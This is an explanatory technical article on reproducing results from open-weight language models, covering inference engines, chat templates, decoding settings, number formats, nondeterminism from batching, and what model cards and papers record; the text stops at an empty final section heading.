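# Reproducible release of open-weight language models: inference settings, model cards, and checks after compression and fine-tuning

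## What released weights determine and what they leave open

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training. Together with the model's architecture, they determine how it responds to a given input. Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts a model as open source only if its developer also releases the code, documents the training data and grants a permissive licence.

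Open-weight models handled 78% of the text processed through OpenRouter in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, according to the company's *State of AI 2026*. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) reports that open-weight models appeared in 44.0% of the year's research papers that used a single model family and in 87.2% of those that used several.

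Two people who download the same weights can still get different answers and test scores. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B several times on the 1,319 school-level problems of the GSM8K mathematics test, changing only the maximum reply length, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token score would be plausible for a mediocre model, but 59.2% of the replies had reached the limit.

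### Who makes the choices

Up to four parties are involved in producing a reported result from a set of weights. The developer trains the model and publishes a checkpoint, which is one exact saved set of weights identified by a revision number or file hash. Developers usually publish on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of the leading open models there by March 2026. The checkpoint comes with a model card, a document that describes what the model is, how to run it, how the developer tested it and where it fails.

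A modifier changes the checkpoint by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or quantizing it (storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time). A provider runs a checkpoint on its own machines and sells access to it. Some customers go through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that passes each request to one of several providers. An evaluator gives the model test questions and computes a score from its replies.

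One organisation can hold several of these roles. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, as IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so one company supplies the original weights and another sets the running conditions. A model is harder to trace when it passes through more companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned, in a joint report with the chamber's select committee on China, that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees were worried about dependence on Chinese technology, but undisclosed origins are a problem for models from any country, because someone who cannot identify the original checkpoint cannot compare the altered one with it.

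### From a question to an answer

A chat model, like any other language model of this kind, can only continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face explains in *Chat templates*. Software therefore has to turn a conversation into one sequence first, and the chat template is the rule for doing that. It adds control tokens, which show the model where one speaker stops and another begins. In the example in *Templates for Chat Models*, one control token opens each user message and another closes it, while the assistant's messages get neither. Hugging Face notes that conventions differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model.

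The developer chooses the template by training the model on conversations in that format, but whoever runs the model applies it and can apply the wrong one. They may also insert a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, which the user may never see.

Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. This step leaves little to decide as long as everyone uses the tokenizer that came with the checkpoint.

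The inference engine, the software that runs the model (commonly vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Hugging Face's transformers), then performs a forward pass. This combines the tokens with the weights, layer by layer, through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces one score for every entry in the vocabulary. In exact arithmetic, the checkpoint and the token sequence would fully determine those scores, but computers round numbers, and the number format determines how coarsely. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 uses 16 and covers nearly the same range with far fewer digits, so 3.14159 becomes 3.140625. FP8 uses 8. A 4-bit format has only sixteen possible codes, so the software has to keep a separate scaling factor for each small block of weights to make them usable. For a model with eight billion weights, the weights alone take up about 32 gigabytes in FP32, 16 in BF16, 8 in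 FP8 and a little over 4 in a 4-bit format. To save this space, modifiers and providers often use a different format from the one the developer released.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains that this order can vary between runs of the same model, which leaves small differences in the results. Two inference engines can also produce slightly different scores from identical weights because they organise their arithmetic differently.

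The engine now converts scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three possible first words, with invented scores: "The" at 2.0, "Canberra" at 1.5 and "Sydney" at 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%. At 0.6 they are 68%, 30% and 2%, because a lower temperature favours the leader.

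Decoding picks one token from this list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "The". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, often after a cut such as top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With the same weights, "Sydney" can never be the first word when top-p is 0.9, but it would come up about once in thirteen tries at temperature 1 without the cut.

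These numbers can come from the user, the model's developer or the inference engine. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* refers customers to the developer's configuration file, which gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. If the file has no value for a parameter, Together AI doesn't pass one on. Modular's engine uses the user's values first, then those in the developer's file, then its own defaults. "Default settings" in a published result can therefore mean the developer's recommendation, the engine's fallback or a mixture of the two.

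The engine appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches the length limit. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ because each token is input for all later ones. One run might produce "Canberra." and another "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A human reader would accept both, but a scoring program that checks for an exact match with the single word would mark the second wrong.

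A model's inference protocol is the full written set of choices under which it runs: the checkpoint, engine, number format, chat template, decoding parameters and limits. A download includes the checkpoint and, at best, recommendations for the rest.

### Three things "reproducible" can mean

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveyed nearly thirty years of definitions and found that different authors use "replicate" and "reproduce" to mean different things. For a released language model, it helps to distinguish three goals.

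The strictest standard is identical tokens, meaning that the same input always produces the same sequence of tokens. Verma reserves this standard for tracing software faults, forensic audits, and replaying training episodes in which later events depend on the exact text. It is demanding because the record must include the hardware, the driver versions and even the other requests the machine was handling at the time. Verma warns that a complete record still does not guarantee an exact match.

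A looser goal is to obtain the same score within a stated error. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's definition, which *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adopts, a different team should obtain the measurement "with stated precision". The economic historians quoted above argue for something similar, which they call ε-reproducibility, after the usual mathematical symbol for a small quantity. Insisting on exact repetition, they say, would force researchers to give up the best available model output and any project too large for their computing budget. Most practical users need this looser kind of reproducibility, including evaluators publishing benchmark results, providers changing engines, and modifiers who want to claim that a compressed model still works.

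Reproducibility can also mean reaching the same conclusion. Gundersen defines it as the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following the original investigators' documentation, though the outputs and even the analysis may differ. Readers of research and buyers choosing between two models need this kind of reproducibility. How much error they can tolerate depends on the claim. If model A beats model B by ten points, a one-point drift doesn't change which model ranks higher, but the same drift can erase a half-point lead.

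Meeting one reproducibility goal does not guarantee meeting the others. Verma tested Qwen3-8B with and without prefix caching, which saves time by reusing the computation for opening text that prompts share. Across five sets of 200 GSM8K questions under greedy decoding, 46.9% of the replies changed in wording, while average accuracy changed by 0.10 percentage points. That result fails a requirement for identical tokens but nearly meets one for the same score. Even with so similar a score, 1.5% of the questions went from right to wrong, and roughly as many went from wrong to right.

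Identical tokens can also hide unsafe behavior. *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) points out that greedy decoding shows only one reply per question, which may look harmless even when a sizeable share of the model's probability lies on unsafe replies. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one sampled reply out of twenty, a thousand identical greedy runs may never reveal it. Gundersen sees little if any value in a second person running the same program on the same hardware, since that only shows that "someone else pushes a button". This seems right as a judgment about scientific evidence, but an engineer tracing a fault still needs a rerun to give the same result.

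All three goals start from the finished weights. Retraining the model would require its training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power, and would normally produce different weights. None of the open models in the CSET sample came with its pretraining data, so outsiders could rerun these models but not retrain them.

### How open a model has to be

Whether weights are enough depends on what a researcher wants to infer. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) address this question in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* by identifying three problems with closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a developer's service.

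A product name does not identify a fixed model, because the developer can change or withdraw the model behind it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which results on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Withdrawal is worse than a change. Blankvoort (2026) reports in *The benefits of open-source AI* that nearly a hundred papers had relied on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex when the company announced its end in March 2023, and that nobody could repeat their work afterwards.

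Another problem is credit assignment. A commercial chat service may wrap the language model in a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and an undisclosed decoding method, so an observer cannot tell which part produced the behaviour. The last problem is information restriction. The service returns text, but researchers need probabilities to answer many questions. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, for instance, they compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and to a minimally altered, incorrect one. Asking the model which sentence is correct tests its skill at answering questions about language instead.

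Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights suffice for evaluating a model and comparing it with others. Closed models could in principle serve these purposes, but only if their developers removed the obstacles. Open weights are only sometimes enough for research into a model's internal mechanisms, and closed models never are. Studying how training data shaped a behaviour, or whether test questions leaked into that data, requires the data too. A few model families, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, provide it along with training code and intermediate checkpoints. Closed models remain adequate for showing that some system can do a task, for producing solutions that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs, and for studying how people interact with the products they use.

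The strongest models are often closed, but Michaelov and colleagues argue that a reported score is no reason to prefer a closed model when the conditions behind the score are unknown. That is fair for claims about why a model performs well, or whether it will do so again. It is less help to someone who wants to know what the best current system can do and has to settle for a result that may not last. Their answer to a second objection, the cost of running large models, is weaker. They recommend cheap hosted copies of open-weight models and say that these solve the versioning problem, yet they also list quantization, hardware and software versions as sources of irreproducibility. A provider chooses all three, so two providers can offer models under the same name that behave differently.

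Miller and colleagues approached the question from practice. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight open model families, and identified 258 whose work required access to the weights. For comparison they examined 137 papers that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of use they distinguished, five are impossible without weights:

- continued pretraining, which broadens a model's general knowledge with large amounts of new text
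- compression
- combining models or parts of models
- testing models on different hardware
- other modifications of the model itself

Two more uses, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly require weights, because developers of closed models offer only narrow versions of them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, limited data files to 512 megabytes and let customers adjust only a few settings. Fine-tuning was the most common use, in 67% of the papers, followed by examination and compression at 27% each. The CSET researchers counted only papers that needed weights, leaving out those that only prompted an open model, so these figures don't measure how often scientists use open models in general.

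The eighth use is prompting, meaning any study of inputs and outputs, which includes most benchmark testing. It requires no weights. Michaelov and colleagues seem to disagree, since they consider closed models unsuitable for most evaluation, but they were asking what others can rely on afterwards, whereas the CSET researchers were asking what a scientist is able to do. Anyone with an account can obtain a score for a closed model, but a second evaluator can obtain it again only if the developer has kept the same system running. With open weights, the second evaluator can keep a copy of the checkpoint and needs only the first evaluator's account of how they ran it.

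## Recording the inference settings

The record of inference settings has to be more detailed than most people would expect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured how much a score can change when someone switches the inference engine and tries to keep everything else the same. It compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. The five models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B, are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The tests were GSM8K, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the short factual questions of SimpleQA Verified and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

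Every model ran in FP16, a 16-bit number format, on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. The researchers applied each model's chat template themselves, so that no engine would use its own version, and repeated every configuration with twelve random seeds. The table gives the gap, in points, between the six engines' highest and lowest scores for each model and test.

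| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.08 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 10.24 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.59 | 16.60 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The widest gap is between 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama. The three Qwen3 models' scores hardly changed on the same test, so a general difference in rounding is an unlikely cause. The GPQA gaps are more even, but that test has only 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point. The gap for Qwen3 4B is about eight questions.

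Answers changed more often than scores did. The DeepSeek model's answers differed between Ollama and transformers on 27.37% of the GSM8K questions, more than 360 of 1,319. On GPQA, its replies averaged over 9,000 tokens shorter under Ollama. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the share of successful attacks on it differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B was consistently resistant. Pape and colleagues did not trace the cause of this difference, so it may have little to do with rounding.

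Changing the engine rarely changed the models' ranking. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, the five models finished in the same order as with transformers. The exception was on GPQA, where two models scored close together. Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by five questions with transformers but lost to it by one with LMDeploy. However, the models in this study were mostly far apart in ability, while the top entries on leaderboards are often separated by fractions of a point.

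### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

The largest gaps came from things Ollama and LMDeploy did automatically. Many developers train their models on sequences that begin with a start-of-sequence token, and the templates for Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek model already insert it. Ollama added a second one, even with its raw option on, which should pass text through unchanged. LMDeploy also added a second one for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama and 7.35 for DeepSeek under Ollama, and by 4.70 points for DeepSeek under LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B did not have this problem because its template has no start token.

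Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, to discourage the model from going round in circles. If z is such a token's score and r the penalty, the usual rule is

z′ = z/r if z is positive, and z′ = z·r if z is negative

so a penalty of 1.0 changes nothing. Suppose the correct next digit in a calculation has a score of 20 and a wrong digit has 19. Greedy decoding would take the correct one. If the correct digit came up earlier in the working and the wrong one didn't, a penalty of 1.1 cuts 20 to 18.2 and the wrong digit wins. Arithmetic reuses the same ten digits all the time, and a reasoning model's long working gives this many chances to happen. Setting the penalty to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67.

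Pape and colleagues tested each correction separately. For Llama, the two gains add up to 10.01 points, almost exactly its 9.93-point shortfall against transformers. For DeepSeek, they add up to 19.02 points, more than its 16.60-point shortfall, so the two faults must overlap. Someone who knows about these defaults can correct them.

Numerical drift is harder to remove. Four of the engines switch on prefix caching by default, which splits the computation differently and so changes the order of the additions. Several replay recorded sequences of GPU operations, known as CUDA graphs, to save time. Llama.cpp and Ollama keep intermediate sums in 32 bits. When two tokens tie for the highest score, PyTorch, the library underneath transformers, takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy takes whichever its parallel search happens to return first. The researchers compared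 the models' internal values layer by layer and found that small differences built up until a different token scored highest, rather than a fault in any single place.

Individual optimisations changed reported scores by up to 3.54 points, or seven GPQA questions. Both changes of that size were with the DeepSeek model, one under Ollama with prefix caching off and the other under LMDeploy with its tie-breaking patched. In both cases, the engine still had its faulty defaults. Under vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, switching off prefix caching or CUDA graphs changed scores by at most 1.52 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Some gaps between engines are larger. On GPQA, Qwen3 30B scored 45.45% with both transformers and Ollama but 40.15% with vLLM, and the known defaults don't explain the difference.

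Repeating a run doesn't reveal these gaps. Most of the twelve-seed averages have a standard deviation of zero, because greedy decoding on a machine running little else tends to give the same result each time. Ollama's 61.87% was as stable as the reference score. The gaps also persisted when the set-up changed, reaching 17.2 points on a different graphics processor, the L40, and staying about as large at a temperature of 0.7.

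### What the model reads

The first entry in an inference protocol is the checkpoint, identified by its commit hash because the model's name is not enough. The hash identifies the exact state of every file in the repository, including small files that developers edit after release. For example, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, pinned a notice of a chat template update to the Hugging Face page of GLM-5.3-Flash after releasing the model. Anyone who downloads by name gets the newest files, so two people who download at different times can have identical weights but different templates. Usually the only sign is an unexplained change in score between downloads.

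Hashes also help in tracing faults. A user of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 found that some replies turned into endless exclamation marks, and described the search for the cause on Hugging Face. The hashes of all 64 weight files matched the originals, so the download was not corrupted. The fault appeared in two versions of vLLM, with greedy decoding and with sampling, and with or without the model's earlier reasoning in its context. These checks did not identify the cause, but each recorded setting helped the user rule out a possible one.

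The tokenizer needs its own entry when someone has altered or replaced it. A mismatched tokenizer produces obvious nonsense, but a doubled start token is more dangerous because the replies still read well and only the score drops. The most reliable record is the list of token IDs that the model received for one sample question. A second evaluator can quickly compare it with their own list, where any extra start token would appear at the beginning.

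The switches in a chat template can change between versions of the same model. GLM-5.2 let users turn reasoning off with a setting called enable_thinking. One user reported on Hugging Face that when they tried this with GLM-5.3 under vLLM, the answers contained phrases such as "Let me think carefully". The new template ignores that setting, and the request produced no error message. The template uses a setting called reasoning_effort instead, and the model has no mode without reasoning. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the template treats any effort level other than low or high as the maximum, so a user who asks for "medium" gets the longest reasoning. A protocol therefore has to list the switches the caller set as well as the template file.

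The record should include the exact text of the system prompt, or state that it was empty. Templates can also add text. The template in the Hugging Face repository *GLM-5.3* (2026) inserts a system message giving the reasoning effort even when the user supplies no system prompt. If the record omits a system prompt, the most likely sign is a later change in tone, length or willingness to answer, which is easy to blame on the weights.

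### How the engine writes the reply

Authors often report only temperature and top-p as decoding parameters. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) give more detail. They name vLLM as the engine for their seven open-weight models, give a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 1, say that they switched reasoning off or reduced it where they could, and list exact checkpoints in an appendix. But temperature was also 0 in the Ollama runs where the repetition penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's score by more than eleven points. A complete entry gives the value of every parameter that can change the choice of token, including top-k (a cap on the number of candidates) and the penalties, and lists those left at their defaults.

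The ambiguity of "default settings" affects safety research too. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested how five small models respond to harmful requests in disguised spellings. Maddula ran them on Ollama with "the default decoding parameters of each model" and collected one reply per prompt. If Ollama's own repetition penalty was in force, it may have changed the replies. Maddula rightly reported the results for a sixth model, gpt-oss 20B, separately because part of its run had used a different configuration.

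Even a developer's recommendation can be ambiguous. According to a Hugging Face thread, the card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave two sets of values for the same mode and task. One had a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and a presence penalty of 1.5, and the other had 1.0, 40 and 2.0. The two sets now agree, but "we used the recommended settings" in a paper from before the card changed could mean either. Recommendations also vary with the task. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA lists a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tests and 1.0 for agentic ones, in which the model works through many steps with tools.

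The output limit is easy to overlook because example code already sets one. Hugging Face generates sample code for each model, and its transformers example for GLM-5.3 stopped after 40 tokens, though the limit had changed to 256 by November 2026. Z.ai allowed up to 163,840 tokens in one of its own tests of the model. A limit that is too low produces many replies of the same length, often with no final answer, as in Verma's GSM8K runs. It can also distort safety tests, because a reply could look safe if it is cut off before the harmful part. Maddula reports that many responses from Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B end before completion, so the judge had to label partial text. Mistral 7B alone accounted for 85% of the harmful answers in the study.

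For a reasoning model, the record also needs to state whether the application sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it along with its earlier answers, or removes that reasoning. GLM-5.3's template controls this with a switch called clear_thinking, which is off by default. That keeps the old reasoning, but Z.ai advises turning the switch on for ordinary chat. The setting affects the model's input from the second turn onwards, so single-question tests can't reveal a mistake in it. The mistake would appear in long conversations and tool-using tasks, where each turn builds on the last.

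### The software and hardware underneath

Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines, hosting platforms and routers in January 2026. Their experiments used specific versions, including Ollama 0.13.5 and vLLM 0.10.2. Later releases may have different defaults, so the version number matters as much as the name. Without it, a second evaluator typically finds a difference in results that they can reproduce every time on their own machine but cannot explain.

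Evaluations would be slower if everyone used transformers, the reference engine. It produced about 12 tokens a second with Qwen3 30B, compared with 137 for SGLang. Transformers had the best average rank across the tests, but its lead was too small to show that it is better than any one of the other engines. Pape and colleagues recommend choosing the engine before looking at any results, because an evaluator who tries several could report only the highest score.

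Engines also need a parser to separate a model's reasoning from its answer. NVIDIA (2026) gives a differently named parser for each of three engines in its instructions for Nemotron 3 Ultra. With SGLang, users who want tools must also set two template switches in every request, or the engine won't separate reasoning and tool calls correctly. If the parser is wrong, reasoning can end up in the answer, or the answer can come back empty, and a scoring program would count either as wrong.

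A release should state which parts of the model use which number format, because a label such as "FP8" doesn't specify this. GLM-5.3's weights are in FP8, but its configuration file lists several hundred parts that stay at higher precision, including the input embedding and output layers. Someone else's "FP8 version" could round those parts too. Published scores also need the format stated. NVIDIA reports Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores in both BF16 and NVFP4, its 4-bit format. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, the model scored 71.9 in BF16 and 69.7 in NVFP4, so a reader who sees only the model's name can't tell which score applies.

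Hardware often determines the other settings. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user who deployed Kimi K3 on sixteen NVIDIA H200 processors reported that most official instructions were for newer chips. The vLLM version couldn't load the weights because of a memory fault, but SGLang worked. Someone with that equipment can't follow a protocol that specifies vLLM, and should expect some differences in results from the change of software alone.

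The record should state whether prefix caching is on and what number format the cache uses. Prefix caching can make the wording of outputs depend on the order of requests. The cache stores intermediate results for tokens the engine has already processed, and its format can be coarser than that of the weights. If a coarser format does harm, most of it is likely to occur on long inputs, where the model relies on more stored results.

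### What researchers report

Pape and colleagues also checked how often published work contains this information. They started with more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. A language model picked out 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves, then searched each for the name of an engine and a link to code.

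Three-quarters of the papers had a link to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 without one, 820 (36%) named the engine. Another 460 papers linked to a GitHub repository that was empty, deleted or contained only documentation, and 180 of those papers named the engine. That leaves 1,717 papers, about one in five, that neither linked to usable code nor named the engine.

Among the 5,638 GitHub repositories that contained code, 3,860 (68%) had a file specifying the software environment. The published figure is 63% because it also counts dead links in the total. Having such a file may not be enough to reproduce the results, since it may list vLLM without a version number, or list several engines without showing which one was used.

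The survey doesn't give an overall rate for naming the engine, because the researchers checked the text only where code was missing. Their summary that papers "rarely" report the inference setup is a little strong, since 36% did name an engine, though far fewer would count if they also had to report the version, cache settings and penalties. The automatic sorting was fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 50 papers by hand at each stage, they agreed with the model on 88% of its choices of relevant papers, 96% of its code links and 94% of its engine names.

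### Files that carry the settings

Developers already publish some of these settings with a model in machine-readable files. The most common is generation_config.json, the developer's file of defaults that Together AI and Modular consult. Z.ai's 177-byte *generation_config.json* for GLM-4.7 contains three end-of-reply tokens, a padding token, a temperature of 1.0 and the version of transformers that wrote it. The GLM-5 file, which a user reposted as ASI233's *generation_config.json*, adds a top-p of 0.95. An engine that recognises only one of the three end-of-reply tokens may run past the end of a reply and begin writing the user's next message.

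The file holds only one set of values. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* guide recommends a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons and 0.6 when it answers instantly, so the value for at least one mode has to come from somewhere else. An engine may also ignore the file even when it is in the repository. vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling* explains that older versions of the engine used the file only if the user asked for it. Later vLLM documentation says the engine applies the file by default, so the same script can sample differently after an upgrade.

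That change surprised at least one user, who found that raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-VL made no difference when the model ran as a server. A maintainer of vLLM (2025) traced this to the model's own file, which set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. With a top-k of 1, only the most likely token can be sampled, whatever the temperature. At that point the new default applied only to vLLM's server, so a script that loaded the same weights directly still sampled normally.

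The chat template file sets the layout of a conversation and the default for each switch, but it doesn't record which switches an evaluator changed. A template also may not work in every inference engine. In November 2026, GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page had an open proposal to make its template work in llama.cpp. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI also defined a response format called harmony, which puts reasoning, tool calls and the final answer in separate labelled channels, making the answer easier to extract. Like a template, harmony doesn't record the temperature, output limit, engine or hardware.

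Software versions are best shared in a container, a package that holds an engine together with the libraries it needs. NVIDIA names an exact container for each engine in its Nemotron instructions, such as version 0.22.0 for vLLM. Hugging Face's automatic instructions for GLM-5.3 use the "latest" SGLang container and install vLLM with no version number, so two people who follow them a month apart may be running different software. Even a fixed container does not include the options someone chose when starting it. Red Hat's documentation shows that vLLM can read those options from a settings file and has a command that collects details of the machine. The container's version, the settings file and the command's output would together cover most of the software and hardware entries, but not the temperature or the output limit, which are usually set in each request.

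Developers' serving recipes, the commands they publish for starting a model, come closest to a full protocol, but they still need checking. NVIDIA states in the introduction to its Nemotron recipes that all of them store the cache in NVFP4, but only the SGLang command does. The commands for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine, set FP8. A user who relied on the introduction would therefore record the wrong cache format for two of the three engines. Prefix caching also varies, since the vLLM command turns it on and one of the TensorRT-LLM configurations turns it off. A recipe may also not have been tested for accuracy. The launch version of SGLang's *Kimi K3* guide included the warning that "Accuracy has not been re-measured on any cell", where a cell is a combination of hardware and settings.

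### A filled-in protocol

GLM-5.3 is a good test of how much of an evaluation protocol a reader can recover from public files alone. The model scores 62.5 with tools allowed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to its model card. The table lists the protocol for that result, drawn from the model card and the repository.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | zai-org/GLM-5.3, commit aca966e4e02791568aa6a4ced368624b3d897f42, last changed 4 September 2026 |
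| Tokenizer | The one in the same commit |
| Chat template | The one in the same commit, with reasoning effort at its default, max |
| Start tokens | Two, which the template inserts |
| System prompt | "Reasoning Effort: Max", from the template; any further text missing |
| Decoding parameters | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95; top-k and penalties missing |
| Output limit | 163,840 tokens, within a total context of 300,000 |
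| Earlier reasoning | Kept by default; setting for this test missing |
| Engine and version | Missing |
| Number format | FP8 with listed exceptions in the download; format for this test missing |
| Hardware | Missing |
| Caching | Missing |

Z.ai gives more detail than many developers, and the upper half of the table is nearly complete. The commit hash identifies the files that people could download in September, but Z.ai may have tested different ones, since another score on the card dates from 14 August, three weeks before that commit. The 300,000-token context also depended on a "context management strategy", which determines what to discard when a long task fills the available space. Z.ai doesn't describe this strategy on the card, though it could affect the score as much as any entry in the table.

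The settings for Humanity's Last Exam apply only to that test. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, Z.ai used a top-p of 1 and a limit of 65,536 tokens, and for the programming test DeepSWE it lowered the temperature to 0.95. An evaluator who applied the Humanity's Last Exam settings to the whole card would use the wrong protocol for most of its scores.

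## Repeating a run: identical output or repeated sampling

Two runs of GLM-5.3 would produce different text even with every row of that table filled in, because sampling at a temperature of 1.0 chooses each token partly at random. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but it reliably repeats a reply only if the model computes the same scores each time, which it often doesn't. An evaluator can force the arithmetic to repeat, but this is slower and works only under certain conditions. They can instead accept the variation, sample several answers to each prompt and report the uncertainty.

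### How server load changes an answer

A small sum in BF16 shows why rounding makes the order of addition matter. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078, and adding less than half that step to 1 has no effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the same three numbers in two orders:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

The two small numbers don't change the total when added one at a time, but their sum is just large enough to raise it by one step. FP32 has much smaller steps, so both orders give the same total.

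If numbers were always added in the same order, the same rounding errors would occur every time and the output would repeat. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why the order changes. They repeated one matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results were bit-for-bit identical. But the result for a single row of numbers changed when they processed it in a batch of 2,048 rows instead of alone.

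Inference engines also group waiting requests into batches and run each batch through the model together, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can take a share of the rows and add up each row's numbers from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. This saves time but changes the order of addition. A user who sends the same question at noon and at midnight can therefore get slightly different scores from the same server, with no way of seeing why.

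Differences in token probabilities between runs matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply. It received 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later, at other near-ties.

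### Fixing the order of addition

The lab's remedy is batch invariance, meaning the engine adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Three operations in a forward pass involve long sums, and all three needed new kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor.

Normalisation rescales a token's internal values to keep them in a manageable range, using the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's sum on a single core, even if other cores are idle.

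Standard matrix multiplication software chooses different kernels for different batch sizes, and some kernels split a sum between cores. Thinking Machines Lab used a single configuration for every batch size. This was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library, and the gap was larger for very small batches.

Attention, the operation that lets each token draw on all the earlier ones, is the hardest to fix. Its sums get longer as the conversation grows, and the engine may compute a long prompt all at once, in chunks, or partly from its cache. The lab first arranged cached and new tokens in a single layout, so that the sum is laid out the same way in all three cases. It then set a constant size for the pieces into which the kernel divides a long sum. Standard kernels instead set the number of pieces, which depends on how many cores are free. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might use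 four pieces of 250, while the batch-invariant kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical, but generation was slower. On one graphics processor, vLLM normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

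### What deterministic modes cost and cover

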